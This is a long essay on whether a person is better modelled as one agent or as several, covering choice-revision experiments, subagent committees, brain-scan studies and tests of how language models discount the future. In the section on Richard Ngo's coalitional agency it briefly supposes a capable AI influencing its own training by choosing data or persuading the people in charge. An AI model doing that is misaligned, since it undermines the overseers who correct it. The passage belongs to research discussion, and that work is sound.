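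They then ran a new experiment on the independence of irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans online. People who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected an average of 21 percent of their violations, compared with 7 percent for the opposite rule. In the Ohio State data, the figures were 71 percent and 17 percent. The effect is real for this rule but much smaller online. Inattention may be one reason, since 51 percent of the online participants accepted the opposite rule, even though it makes little sense.

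Bayle and colleagues suggest that people fix violations of simple rules but fail to recognize violations of complicated ones. The revisions fit this pattern for five of the six rules. The exception is the rule of making the same choice when offered the same options again, which is simple but showed no significant effect. However, so few participants had accepted the opposite rule that the comparison could hardly have detected an effect.

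In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) argue that the original design favoured the axioms. Showing the axioms beside absurd rules may have made them look better, and participants who rejected an axiom at the start never got to reconsider the choices that broke it. In their own experiment in Bonn, 237 people judged four axioms without absurd rules alongside, then reviewed all their choices, including those that already fitted the axioms.

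They also displayed the lotteries so that people could see reasons for breaking an axiom. In one choice, both lotteries had a 20 percent chance of paying 30 euros. The first also had a 42 percent chance of paying 9 euros, and the second only a 38 percent chance, so the first was better. But whenever the second lottery paid 30 euros, the first would have paid nothing. Someone who dreads regretting the missed 30 euros might knowingly choose the second.

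Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and following it, and as intentional if they ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. About 70 percent of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. Just under half of the participants could be clearly classified. Of these, about 24 percent never broke an axiom, 24 percent broke one only by mistake, and 52 percent only intentionally.

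The table lists these results beside the earlier ones. The reanalysis column shows whether people revised significantly more often in favor of the rule than in favor of its opposite.

| Rule | Ohio State: conflicts in which people changed their lotteries | Reanalysis: more revision than for the opposite | Bonn: clear violations that were intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 78% | Yes | Not tested |
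| Transitivity | 66% | Yes | 73% |
| Treat identical options identically | 79% | No | 75% |
| Ignore what two lotteries have in common | 55% | No | 91% |
| Take the lottery with better chances throughout | 29% | No | 45% |
| Keep the same choice after mixing both lotteries with a third | 34% | No | Not tested |

Much of the disagreement comes from which participants the researchers counted. When Herweg and colleagues left out people who had not endorsed an axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the share of violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. Mistakes then significantly outnumbered intentional violations for one axiom, and neither was significantly more common for the other three.

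Their definitions also treat inaction unevenly. A violation counts as a mistake only if the person changes their lottery choices, but someone who rejected the axiom at the start and then changes nothing counts as breaking it on purpose. Some of the 70 percent may therefore have changed nothing because they were tired or indifferent.

### Considered preference or pressure to agree

People may revise their choices because they find a rule convincing, or because a researcher has pointed out a conflict and seems to expect them to resolve it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment with 500 people, which covered only the rule about mixing lotteries, gives reason to suspect the second explanation. People changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 31 percent of conflicts with it, and to fit the opposite rule in 31 percent of conflicts with that one.

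The same experiment included puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Participants who scored below average on them were about twice as likely to change their lottery choices as to drop the axiom (36 against 17 percent). Those who scored above average did each about equally often (27 and 30 percent). If reflection led people to accept this axiom, the more reflective participants should have been more likely to keep it. But the high scorers may also have understood better that they were free to reject it.

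The strongest evidence for reflection comes from *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020). The researchers asked 596 Cornell University students to imagine investing for retirement. At 35 the students could choose a safe or a risky investment, and at 50 those with the risky one would choose again between safer and riskier options. The researchers presented these decisions in seven ways, and the axioms require the same answer each time. In one version, students chose as if they had reached 50 and knew how their first investment had turned out. In another, they planned in advance for either outcome.

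The researchers showed students pairs of their answers that conflicted and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. Students could keep both answers, change one or swap both. They also saw pairs that already agreed and altered those only 1.9 percent of the time, so the invitation to revise was not enough to make them change their answers. When the answers conflicted, students revised them to agree 46 percent of the time.

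Two to four weeks later, 237 students returned and repeated the procedure. Over the two sessions, their rate of conflicting answers fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent, and their rate of circular rankings fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent. They did not improve on one axiom, and still chose differently at 50 depending on whether their plan included having turned down the safe investment at 35.

Students lost some of their consistency between the sessions. The typical student had 6 conflicts at the start of the first session and 2 at the end, but began the second with more than 2. Students' revised answers were only slightly more stable than their original ones. They gave the same answer in both sessions 68.1 percent of the time before revision and 72.2 percent after. Among those who saw the same sums of money both times, the figure rose from 72.5 to 77.7 percent. If revision had mainly uncovered settled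 preferences, we would expect a larger rise.

The students' own explanations suggest the same thing. When asked why they had revised their choices, they said 45.7 percent of the time that they had made a mistake, but 38.4 percent of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. They said they had tried to please the researchers only about 1 percent of the time, though people may not notice or admit this. When students declined to put circular choices in order, the most common reason was that they didn't know which option they preferred, so they may have had no ranking to uncover.

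### Reflection and broken plans

None of these experiments tested whether reflection removes time inconsistency. Nielsen and Rehbeck mention that researchers could use their method to study consistency over time. One of the Cornell axioms is about planning ahead, but every option paid out as yearly spending from the age of 65, so present bias could not favour an option for paying sooner. The students also imagined being 35 and 50 within a single session, so their preferences had no time to shift.

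In the study described earlier that comes closest to answering this question, Chilean students became more patient after writing down their reasons, but the study tested stationarity rather than whether the students kept to their plans.

Extending the lottery method to time would not be straightforward. Suppose that on Monday researchers offer the hyperbolic discounter a rule under which a computer will carry out on Saturday whatever they choose that day. They have good reason to accept, because on Monday they want the 100 units. But accepting wouldn't show that they value consistency, because the rule is a form of precommitment.

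Suppose instead that the researchers wait until Saturday to point out the conflict and ask the person to resolve it. The person can do so by rejecting Monday's choice and taking the 60. They might even accept a rule of always waiting, as long as it starts next time, as in the earlier example with four occasions. So a person could endorse consistency whenever asked and still never keep a plan.

A better test would build on the work experiments. Researchers could have people divide up tedious tasks in advance, then on the day remind half of them of their plan and ask that half to justify any change. If reflection reduces time inconsistency, the reminded half should cut their planned work by less than the others do. This might be because they now want to do the work, or because the reminder helps them keep a resolution they would rather break. To separate the two, researchers could also ask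 what each person would pay that day to get out of the work.

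## Is a person better modelled as one agent or as several?

Reflection removes some conflicts between a person's choices but leaves many others, so a model with one fixed ranking of outcomes will get some behaviour wrong. Whether a model with several agents is better depends on whether its purpose is to predict choices, describe what happens in the brain, or help settle what is good for the person. A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, economists often predict a firm's prices well by treating it as a single profit maximizer, although it consists of people who disagree.

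### What choices can show

A person's choices often can't show whether they have one self or two. With the earlier menu of salad and cake, the 4 units a person loses by resisting the cake could be one self's discomfort or a planner's effort to restrain a doer.

Both a one-agent model and a several-agent model can explain why people chose more cake while remembering seven digits. A distracted planner should lose to temptation more often, and a single person whose dislike of resisting grows with mental load would also eat more cake. Fudenberg and Levine treat this evidence as a reason to relax Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms. They also say their own model can equally well describe a single self whose behaviour comes from two interacting subsystems.

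### Pepperoni or mushroom

Some patterns of choice fit no single ranking. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, imagines someone who prefers a pizza with either pepperoni or mushrooms to a plain one, and a pizza with both to a pizza with only one. They prefer whichever single topping they already have to the other.

No utility function can describe a person who refuses to trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, and who still won't give up the pepperoni when offered the mushroom plus a cent. If the function gave the pizzas equal numbers, the person would be indifferent and would take the cent. If it gave them unequal numbers, the person would be willing to trade in one direction. Yet no trader can run a money pump on them, because their preferences aren't circular.

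A committee of two behaves in exactly this way if one member cares only about having pepperoni, the other cares only about having mushrooms, and either can veto a trade.

| Offer | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain for pepperoni | Gains | No change | Trade |
| Pepperoni for mushroom | Loses | Gains | Veto |
| Mushroom for pepperoni | Gains | Loses | Veto |
| Pepperoni for both | No change | Gains | Trade |

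Wentworth's construction works for any finite set of options, provided the preferences contain no cycles. Each member scores the options on their own scale, and the committee makes a trade only if it lowers nobody's score. The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of scales needed, which is two for the pizzas. Wentworth left choices under uncertainty as an open problem.

With such preferences, what a person ends up with depends on the order of events. Someone with a plain pizza who meets the pepperoni seller first will end up with pepperoni and keep it when the mushroom seller comes by. Wentworth compares this to a financial market, which offers no easy profits but has no utility function, because what it will buy depends on which traders past events have made rich. He argues that evolution selects against waste, but that there is no particular reason for it to select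 against dependence on the past. Since human behaviour looks highly path-dependent, he suggests that people behave approximately like a committee of negotiating utility maximizers.

But the committee is a poor model of temptation. Once it has swapped a 60-unit ticket for a 100-unit one, it never swaps back, because whichever member gained from the first trade would veto the second. The hyperbolic discounter pays for both trades. Wentworth's argument is therefore a better fit for people who stubbornly keep what they have than for people who give in to temptation. One commenter on his post suggested that akrasia looks more like a tug-of-war between groups of subagents, which requires members whose strength changes.

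Even stubbornness doesn't prove that a committee exists, because a single agent who slightly dislikes swapping would also turn down the mushroom pizza plus a cent. The theorem shows only that a committee can describe such a person's choices, not how the person makes them.

### Would the members make a contract?

In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell argued against the committee model. They said that members with vetoes block trades that would help them all over time, so the members have reason to make a contract.

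Suppose a committee has two members, one who likes pepperoni pizza and one who likes mushroom, and each can veto any swap. On Monday the committee has a mushroom pizza and can swap it for pepperoni. On Tuesday it has a pepperoni pizza and can swap it for mushroom. The pepperoni member is hungrier on Monday and would get 3 units of utility from pepperoni that day but only 1 on Tuesday. The mushroom member would get 1 unit from mushroom on Monday and 3 on Tuesday. If they veto both swaps, each member gets 1 unit. If they agree in advance to allow both, each gets 3. A committee that keeps this agreement chooses like one agent who maximizes the sum of the two members' utilities. On this argument, pressure to capture such gains should turn several subagents into a single utility maximizer.

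Critics reply that a person may have no preference between two things because they lack information or can't work out which they prefer, and that such a person contains no members who would profit from a contract. An agent also does not need a complete ranking to collect the gain. Both members prefer the pair of swaps to no swaps, so an agent that compares whole plans will choose the pair, and it can still have no preference between the two pizzas on any single day.

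Contracts also need enforcement. By Tuesday the pepperoni member has already had its 3 units and would do better to veto the second swap. Courts can make two people keep their bargain, but a person has only the means already described, such as resolutions and precommitment, and these often fail. So the argument is strongest for systems that can bind themselves easily, and people are not a clear example.

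Wentworth bet that a complete map of the connections in a human brain would look more like several optimizers negotiating than like a single optimizer. Nobody has tested this, but neuroscientists have used brain scans, which are much less detailed, to look for separate patient and impatient valuation systems.

### Two valuation systems or one

Samuel McClure, David Laibson and colleagues ran the first of these studies in 2004. They scanned the brains of 14 people choosing between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum at least two weeks later. The sums ranged from 5 to 40 dollars. The sooner payment came that day, in two weeks or in a month, and each participant received one of the options they had chosen.

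Some brain regions were more active when one of the options was same-day money, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, which respond to rewards. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, which people use for calculation and planning, were equally active at every delay and more active when the decision was hard. When people turned down same-day money, these regions were more active than the first set. The researchers concluded that β reflects an impatient reward system and δ a more patient one that competes with it, much like a doer and a planner.

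A single system could produce the same scans. Anyone who discounts the future values money today more than the same money later, so a brain region that registers value will be more active when money today is on offer. McClure and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for value, but they assumed a constant discount rate of 7.5 percent a week. If someone discounts hyperbolically, that adjustment would be too small for immediate rewards.

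Glimcher, Kable and Louie (2007), in *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, argue that evidence for separate agents must include a brain region that discounts future rewards faster than the person does. They had 10 people make hundreds of choices between 20 dollars now and larger sums after delays of 6 hours to 6 months, and paid them by debit card on the exact date. They fitted a hyperbolic curve to each person's choices, and the discount rate, k, was more than ten times as high for the most impulsive participant as for the most patient. In the medial prefrontal cortex, the ventral striatum and the posterior cingulate cortex, activity rose and fell with the discounted value each person placed on the rewards. They found no region whose activity followed a steeper or shallower curve than the person's choices, and no sign of separate agents.

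In their second experiment, Glimcher and colleagues added 60 days to every option. Participants' choices were just as hyperbolic as before when measured from the earliest date on offer. For example, someone who needed 30 dollars in a month to give up 20 today would also need 30 in three months to give up 20 in two. The beta-delta model predicts that a wait starting in two months looks much easier than one starting today. Glimcher and colleagues conclude that people want rewards "as soon as possible", whether that means now or in two months.

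This result also weakens the study as a test of inner conflict. A person who makes the same choice at both distances won't reverse it as the dates approach, so there is no struggle for a two-system model to explain. The errors of calculation described earlier would produce the same pattern. Both teams used money, for which present bias is weakest. McClure and colleagues later repeated their experiment with thirsty people, using squirts of juice and water as rewards, and again found regions that responded more to immediate rewards, but a single value signal could explain that too.

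Later evidence has mostly gone against the idea of two competing systems. In their review *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, Wang and Monterosso (2025) report that researchers have found the supposedly impatient brain regions no more sensitive to immediate rewards than people's choices imply. Monterosso's laboratory found the supposedly patient regions no more sensitive to delayed ones.

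Brain damage offers a more direct test. If the medial prefrontal cortex belonged to an impatient system, damage there should make people more patient. In *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking*, 12 people with damage to its lower part discounted hypothetical money more steeply than 41 healthy people did. Imagining a personal event on the date of the later payment made both groups more patient. The group with brain damage was small, but the difference was the opposite of what a two-system account predicts.

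A value signal can still have several inputs. In *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC* (2014), Hare, Hakimi and Rangel scanned 27 people choosing between 25 dollars that day and up to 54 dollars after 7 to 200 days. Part of the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when people chose to wait, even after controlling for how much each person valued the delayed sum. Its influence on the ventromedial region, where value signals appear, also increased. Estimates of this influence helped to predict whether a new person would discount more or less than average. Hare and colleagues suggest that the lateral region increases the weight of distant benefits in the value signal.

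Stimulation experiments don't settle whether this is right. In the magnetic stimulation experiment described earlier, disrupting the same region changed people's choices but not how they valued the rewards, which suggests the region affects how people act on a value. *Beta-Band Stimulation of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Through tACS Alters Mental Time Travel* reports that a weak alternating current applied to the region left discounting unchanged. The two methods affect the brain differently, so the results needn't conflict, but together they make it hard to treat the lateral prefrontal cortex as a planner with its own preferences.

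### Selves that take turns, and parts that are not people

Schelling wrote about smokers who want to quit as if each were two people, one who wants a long life and one who loves tobacco. The two take turns in control, and each can act only during its turn. They can't bargain because they are never present together.

In 1986 the social theorist Jon Elster edited *The Multiple Self*, a collection by philosophers, psychologists and economists. His introduction sorted the phenomena that people describe as several selves, including self-deception, weakness of will, changes of preference over time and the effects of cutting the connection between the brain's hemispheres. Elster concluded that, rare pathologies aside, we should not take the idea of several selves very literally, because there is one person who has trouble coordinating beliefs and desires and has to sort them out.

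In most inner conflicts only one side plans ahead, which supports Elster, because two separate agents would both do so. People who want to quit smoking flush their cigarettes away, but smokers in the grip of a craving don't usually throw out their nicotine patches to stop themselves from quitting next week.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, defended a much finer division in *The Society of Mind* (1986). His agents are tiny processes, none of which thinks. In a child playing with blocks, one agent works to build a tower, another to knock it down, and others to get food or sleep. If conflict among an agent's subordinates lasts too long, the agent weakens and a rival takes over, so the child may abandon the blocks and go to eat. Minsky also describes keeping himself awake at work by imagining that a competitor was about to solve the same problem. The agent for work can't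 turn off sleepiness directly, so it uses anger to hold off sleep. He thought direct control would be dangerous, because a person who could turn off hunger might starve.

These proposals face a regress objection. If we explain a person's self-control by a planner that foresees temptation, weighs the future and decides when to exert effort, we have to explain how the planner does these things. Adding a second planner inside the first only postpones the question. The philosopher Daniel Dennett answered that the regress is harmless if each part has fewer abilities than the whole, so that the last parts are simple enough for a machine to do their work. Minsky's agents meet this condition. Thaler and Shefrin's doers nearly do, since each only maximizes its immediate enjoyment. The planner in their model doesn't, because it has most of the abilities that need explaining.

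A real part of a person might be as simple as a habit. Wang and Monterosso describe the standard test, in which a rat learns to press a lever for sunflower seeds and researchers then make it sick after it eats some. A rat that had only a little training then stops pressing, while one that had a lot keeps pressing for food it now finds repulsive. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* explains more generally that an animal or person can value the same thing differently in different conditions because several systems, which process information in incompatible ways, drive behaviour at different times. But a process that ignores whether an outcome is good or bad isn't pursuing a goal, so separate systems can exist without each being an agent.

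The answer also depends on what counts as a self. In *You are both one self and many selves*, the philosopher Luke Roelofs distinguishes a persona, which emerges from mental life as a personality or a set of commitments does, from the substrate that makes mental life possible. A person can have several conflicting personas within one substrate. Plato's argument from inner conflict is much more convincing as a case for several personas than for several substrates.

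### Acting as one person

Christine Korsgaard defends the unity of the self on practical grounds, without claiming that a scan could detect it. In a 1989 article, she replied to Derek Parfit, who had argued that a person's connection to their future self is a matter of degree, depending on things such as how many memories and traits they share. Korsgaard argued that people have to treat themselves as one agent because they have to act. Someone who wants both to go to a party and to stay at home has only one body, so they must choose. In choosing, they can't just wait to see which desire is stronger, but have to regard themselves as the one who decides which to act on.

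Christine Korsgaard argues that people must regard themselves as one agent over time, as well as at any given moment. Almost anything a person does, from boiling an egg to training as a doctor, takes time and makes sense only if the same person carries on. In *Self-Constitution* (2009) she adds that a movement counts as someone's action only if it comes from the whole person, rather than from some force within them.

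The first part of Korsgaard's argument is compatible with time-inconsistent preferences. A hyperbolic discounter who takes 60 units on Saturday has settled on one course and acts on it wholeheartedly. Only Korsgaard's claim about projects applies to this case, and it implies that the person has failed at something they were doing. But people abandon projects and remain agents, as Arpaly's Emily does when she leaves her doctorate. Korsgaard's argument is better as an account of what people are committed to when they make plans than as a prediction of whether they will keep them.

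### Whose preference counts?

Schelling discussed a woman who asks her obstetrician in advance to withhold anaesthetics and then demands them in labour. A model can describe both requests without determining which one the doctor should follow. Embrey points out more generally that a theory with several decision criteria describes what people do, and becomes a theory of what they should do only when someone stipulates which criterion counts.

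Economists usually favour the planner's preferences. When the choice is 60 units on Saturday or 100 on Sunday, the person prefers the 100 all week, switches to the 60 for about a day, and on Sunday would again rather have the 100. People also pay for help keeping their plans, but rarely for help breaking them.

The first argument for the doer is that the doer has to live through the moment, while the woman who made the request in advance was only imagining the pain. The planner can also be too strict, like the misers and workaholics Bénabou and Tirole describe. And a strong preference for the present may be a taste that others have no business correcting.

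Thaler and Shefrin's model makes the disagreement precise. In the earlier example, spending all 300 dollars at once gives the first doer 17.3 units and the other two none, while the planner's weekly limit gives each doer 10. If the doers were three people, the first could reasonably complain about losing 7.3 units, even though the total is higher. If they are one person, the limit is not unjust, because the same person bears the loss and gets the gains. So the case for the planner depends on the person being one self over time, which seems to conflict with the model's description of several selves.

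In 2009 the economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a standard that takes neither side. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another only if they would never choose the other when both are available. This standard does not rank the 60 and 100 units, because the person chooses one at some times and the other at other times. It does imply that paying 6 units to swap tickets and swap them back leaves the person worse off.

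It also applies to the sophisticated person with a free film ticket. They see the first film, worth 3 units, because they expect to give in and use the ticket before the last one, worth 13. With β = 1/2, the last film is worth 6.5 to them in the first week, so they would choose it over the first if they could trust themselves to wait. All their selves prefer the last film to the first, so a ticket valid only for the last week would make them better off whichever selves' preferences count.

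### Where each model does better

Modelling a person as one agent is usually enough when they have a single clear aim or decide well in advance, as when an employee chooses next year's pension contribution. Embrey likewise recommends the single-self model for problems such as maximizing profit.

Modelling a person as one agent who discounts the future steeply also explains a good deal about addiction. Wang and Monterosso report that smokers who receive a small payment or prize for each day without smoking are more likely to get through treatment without a cigarette. The reward for abstaining is immediate, so it competes with the immediate reward of smoking. Their review also describes smokers who would prefer to be non-smokers but want the next cigarette, which does very little harm by itself. One agent can have both preferences, because the first is about a policy and the second is about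 a single act.

Modelling a person as several agents helps explain how people manage themselves. A model of successive selves predicts that someone will write a worse paper on Friday to avoid writing it on Sunday. It is hard to explain this choice without mentioning that they expect that on Saturday they would want to put it off. A committee whose members each have a veto is a natural description of someone who has two job offers and won't leave their current job for either, though they would have stayed in any of the three if they had taken it first.

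A model with several ways of deciding can also explain why people act without thinking. Embrey considers everyday choices such as whether to do homework or watch television. In a model with one self, a teenager who watches television may underestimate the chance that homework will bring a benefit, underestimate the size of that benefit, or discount it too heavily. A model with several ways of deciding adds the possibility that the teenager never considered the future. A prize for good marks might persuade a teenager who discounts heavily, but one who never thinks about marks while the television is on may need someone to switch it off.

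## What do divided-self models predict about the inside of trained AI?

Researchers can't directly check whether a person's mind contains several agents, but they can read and change every number inside a trained AI model while it makes a choice. Most of this work concerns language models, which are trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. Some researchers expect capable models to contain subagents, parts that pursue their own goals. Others think a simpler description would explain just as much.

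### Who expects subagents

The independent researcher Richard Ngo calls his version coalitional agency. He has argued that AI systems may keep unifying their goals as they grow more intelligent, until they pursue one simple goal and nothing else. A coalition of goals is one way this could fail to happen. Ngo makes three assumptions:

1. An AI's goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and protect themselves.
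2. The AI also has a goal of making its other goals more systematic, and bargaining between that goal and the rest shapes how they all develop.
3. Outside incentives don't dictate what the AI does, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

Researchers still dispute whether whole AI models understand their own situation, and the first assumption makes the stronger claim that parts of a model do. Ngo finds this plausible for large parts, such as one that embodies a broad view of the world, and less plausible the smaller the part. The second assumption fails if training rewrites a model regardless of its goals. Ngo replies that a capable AI could influence its own training, for example by choosing the data or persuading the people in charge.

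The third assumption faces a problem that resolutions also face. Nobody enforces an agreement between an AI's parts, and a later version that knows more would have reason to break an earlier version's promise. Ngo answers, much as Ainslie does, that a version that breaks its predecessor's promises has little reason to expect its successors to keep its own. He calls the whole picture speculative.

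Jan Kulveit studies hierarchical agency, his term for the way agents often consist of other agents, as a company consists of departments and employees. He counts a group as an agent if treating it as one, with beliefs and goals, helps predict what it does. In an AI, one part might track whether an answer is helpful and another whether it is harmful. Kulveit wants a mathematical theory that describes the whole and its parts as the same kind of object. He thinks no good one exists yet, and he has no settled test for when a collection of agents becomes an agent itself.

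Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, assumes less about a model's parts, which need not plan or be aware of themselves. On this theory, when a model is rewarded, whatever computation led to the reward grows stronger in similar situations. Training therefore leaves the model with many "shards", each pushing its decisions one way in particular circumstances. A model might acquire one shard from rewards for polite replies and another from rewards for code that passes tests.

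Critics answer that useful agents don't need subagents. A traditional chess program has a goal but no subagents. It searches through possible moves, scores the resulting positions with one formula and picks the best move. Where an agent does have parts, the critics expect that pressure to perform will turn them into mere components. The Portuguese man o' war, for example, is a colony of small organisms so specialized that it behaves like a single animal.

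Ngo replies that precise planning works in chess because a program can calculate so much of the game. An AI in the wider world can't check every plan, so he expects it to need parts that can object to a clever plan even when they can't follow its reasoning.

### How to split any model in two

Critics also ask where the splitting would stop. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that it need not stop anywhere. They represent an agent by the probabilities it gives to possible outcomes. To combine agents, they multiply these probabilities together, each raised to a power that reflects the agent's weight:

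P(outcome) = P₁(outcome)^β₁ × P₂(outcome)^β₂ × ... × Pₙ(outcome)^βₙ / Z

The weights β add up to 1, and Z rescales the results so that the probabilities do too.

Suppose a model chooses between 60 dollars now and 100 dollars later, and picks each half the time. Two equally weighted subagents could produce this behavior, one that waits with probability 0.9 and one that waits with probability 0.1. For each option the formula gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, which rescales to one half. Subagents that wait with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 would fit just as well. The theorem covers any number of subagents and any model that gives every outcome a nonzero probability.

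A model can always be described as having subagents, so a description that fits is no evidence that the model contains any. Lee and colleagues state that the parts in their theory need not match any identifiable circuit or persona in a trained model.

They also asked when subagents benefit from combining, measuring how well an outcome suits a subagent by the logarithm of the probability that the subagent gives it. With only two possible outcomes, one subagent can gain only if the other loses, but with three or more, every subagent can gain. In this theory, then, two subagents choosing between now and later can both gain from a bargain only if there is a third possible outcome.

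### What one training objective leaves open

People's inner conflicts often involve bodily needs. Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating explain much of what animals do, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that nobody is sure which drives, if any, a language model has. Language models don't get hungry or physically tired, so they lack two obvious sources of short-sighted motives.

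Training also looks more unified than a human upbringing. A language model first learns from a single objective, maximizing the probability it gives to text that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, designers usually discount later rewards exponentially, and by Strotz's theorem such an objective never favours breaking a plan. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) had to design their agent to discount hyperbolically.

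Training a system on one objective doesn't guarantee that it will have only one goal. Natural selection favours only reproduction, yet it produced animals that want food and warmth. Livnat and Pippenger's proof that limits on computation can make inner conflict worthwhile applies to machines as well as brains. Language models also learn from text by people with conflicting aims. They work in many different settings, and Dulberg's modular agents coped better than single learners when their surroundings changed. Fedus and colleagues found that learning to value rewards over several time horizons at once often improved a strong agent, even without hyperbolic discounting.

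### Four predictions

If a trained AI resembles a planner with doers, or Ainslie's bargaining interests, four things should follow.

| Prediction | Why it follows | What a test would have to find |
|---|---|---|
| Choices reverse as a reward gets nearer | The short-sighted part gains influence when its reward is close | The AI chooses the larger, later reward in advance and the smaller one when it is due |
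| The AI seeks commitment | The far-sighted part foresees the reversal | The AI gives something up to remove a later option, but won't pay for the opposite restriction |
| The AI has separable parts with rival goals | The planner and the doers pursue different things | Changing one part makes the AI more patient, and changing a different part makes it less so |
| Bundling choices makes the AI more patient | A whole series of rewards is at stake | The AI waits more often when one decision settles several choices |

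Only the prediction about separable parts requires a divided AI. A single agent with a hyperbolic discount curve could fit the other three.

### Is a patient AI a consistent one?

Most experiments have measured how steeply models discount the future, which doesn't show whether they reverse their choices. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a 27-question test that psychologists use on people. Each question offers a choice between a smaller sum today and a larger one later, and the answers give an estimate of k in the hyperbolic formula.

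| Who answered | k per day | Value today of 100 dollars due in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| People (comparison group) | 0.013 | 56 dollars |
| Qwen3-4B, a small open model | 0.0025 | 87 dollars |
| Qwen3-4B, told to answer as a heroin patient | 0.0041 | 80 dollars |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | 91 dollars |

By this measure, models discounted 3 to 8 times less steeply than people. The lowest ratio comes from the model playing a heroin patient.

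An agent with a low k can still reverse its preferences. Suppose an agent with k = 0.0016 can have 100 dollars on one date or 108 dollars 60 days later. On the first date, the 108 dollars are worth 108/1.096 = 98.5 to it, so it takes the 100. A year earlier, the two sums are worth 63.1 and 64.3, so it plans to wait. Its preference reverses 125 days before the smaller payment.

Preference reversals are easier to test in language models than in people because a model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed between conversations. A model that starts each conversation afresh should answer the same question the same way in March as in January, apart from random variation, so it satisfies time invariance almost automatically. By Halevy's argument, a failure of stationarity then implies time inconsistency, so a researcher can predict reversals from a single sitting. The test of hyperbolic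 discounting in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) suits this purpose because it offers a model the same pair of rewards with and without a front-end delay. This method fails for an AI agent that works on one task for days and can reread its own plans, because those plans may change its answer.

The shortcut also requires answers stable enough to count as preferences. Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeated their questions while adjusting the later sum until the answer changed. Qwen3-4B's median k was 0.018, seven times the questionnaire estimate and above the human figure. When it had to write out its reasoning first, adjusting the sum changed its answer on only 10 of the 27 questions. It chose 31 dollars today over 85 dollars in a week, partly because of "potential inflation", and made the same choice when the later sum was 620 dollars. Qwen3-8B, playing a heroin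 patient, chose to receive 54 dollars in 117 days rather than 54 dollars at once, reasoning that the delay might help with impulse control.

Other tests of discounting have given contradictory results:

- In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model discounted the future more steeply than people.
- In *Utility Engineering* (2025), GPT-4o's choices between 1,000 dollars now and other sums up to five years later closely fitted a hyperbola, and larger models fitted one better than smaller models did.
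- In *Artificial Finance* (2025), seven models had weak present bias compared with people in 53 countries. Gemini's median β was 1.13, and four models had a δ above 1, which would mean valuing money more the later it comes.
- In *EconEvals* (2025), Claude 4.5 Sonnet needed a lower return for waiting than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and chose more reliably.

Both the models and the questions differed, so these results don't establish a trend. A model also has no use for the money, so a patient answer may show only that it has learned to compare a return with an interest rate.

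### Deadlines, prompts and marshmallows

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models could take a deadline into account. The models chose between 20,000 dollars in six months and at least 100,000 dollars in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one, two or five years, only the smaller payment could arrive in time. Only frontier models, including several versions of Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the smaller payment in 95 to 100 percent of these cases. Some Claude models seemed to follow a crude rule of taking the early payment whenever the deadline was less than ten years away. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model the researchers studied most closely, chose correctly about half the time.

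That even split came about because the model almost always picked whichever option came first. A divided-self theorist might mistake it for a tie between a patient part and an impatient one. With a two-year deadline, the model changed its answer every time the researchers swapped the order. Some stronger models had the same weakness when there was no deadline.

| Model, no deadline given | Chose the ten-year payment when it came second | Chose it when it came first |
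|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |

Haiku 4.5's choice depended mostly on the order, so its average over both orders, 62 percent for the later payment, could be mistaken for moderate patience. Developers have since released newer models, so the table shows what can go wrong in such tests rather than how current models choose.

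Prompts can also change a model's patience. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, told 12 models to be future-oriented or present-oriented and compared their choices between small sums. The two instructions could shift the estimated discount factor by at most 0.33, from 0.62 to 0.95. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, which both reason before answering, came close. Those two also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. Grok-3 gave the same answer whatever the prompt, and GPT-4o discounted more when told to care about the future. If one sentence can change a model's patience that much, the model has no single k. But following an instruction to be patient or impatient differs from having an inner part with its own wants.

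Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a version of the marshmallow test. Over 20 steps, each representing one minute, the model could eat one marshmallow or wait for two. It ate immediately in 12.5 percent of 19,200 runs, ate later in 11.6 percent, and waited to the end in the rest.

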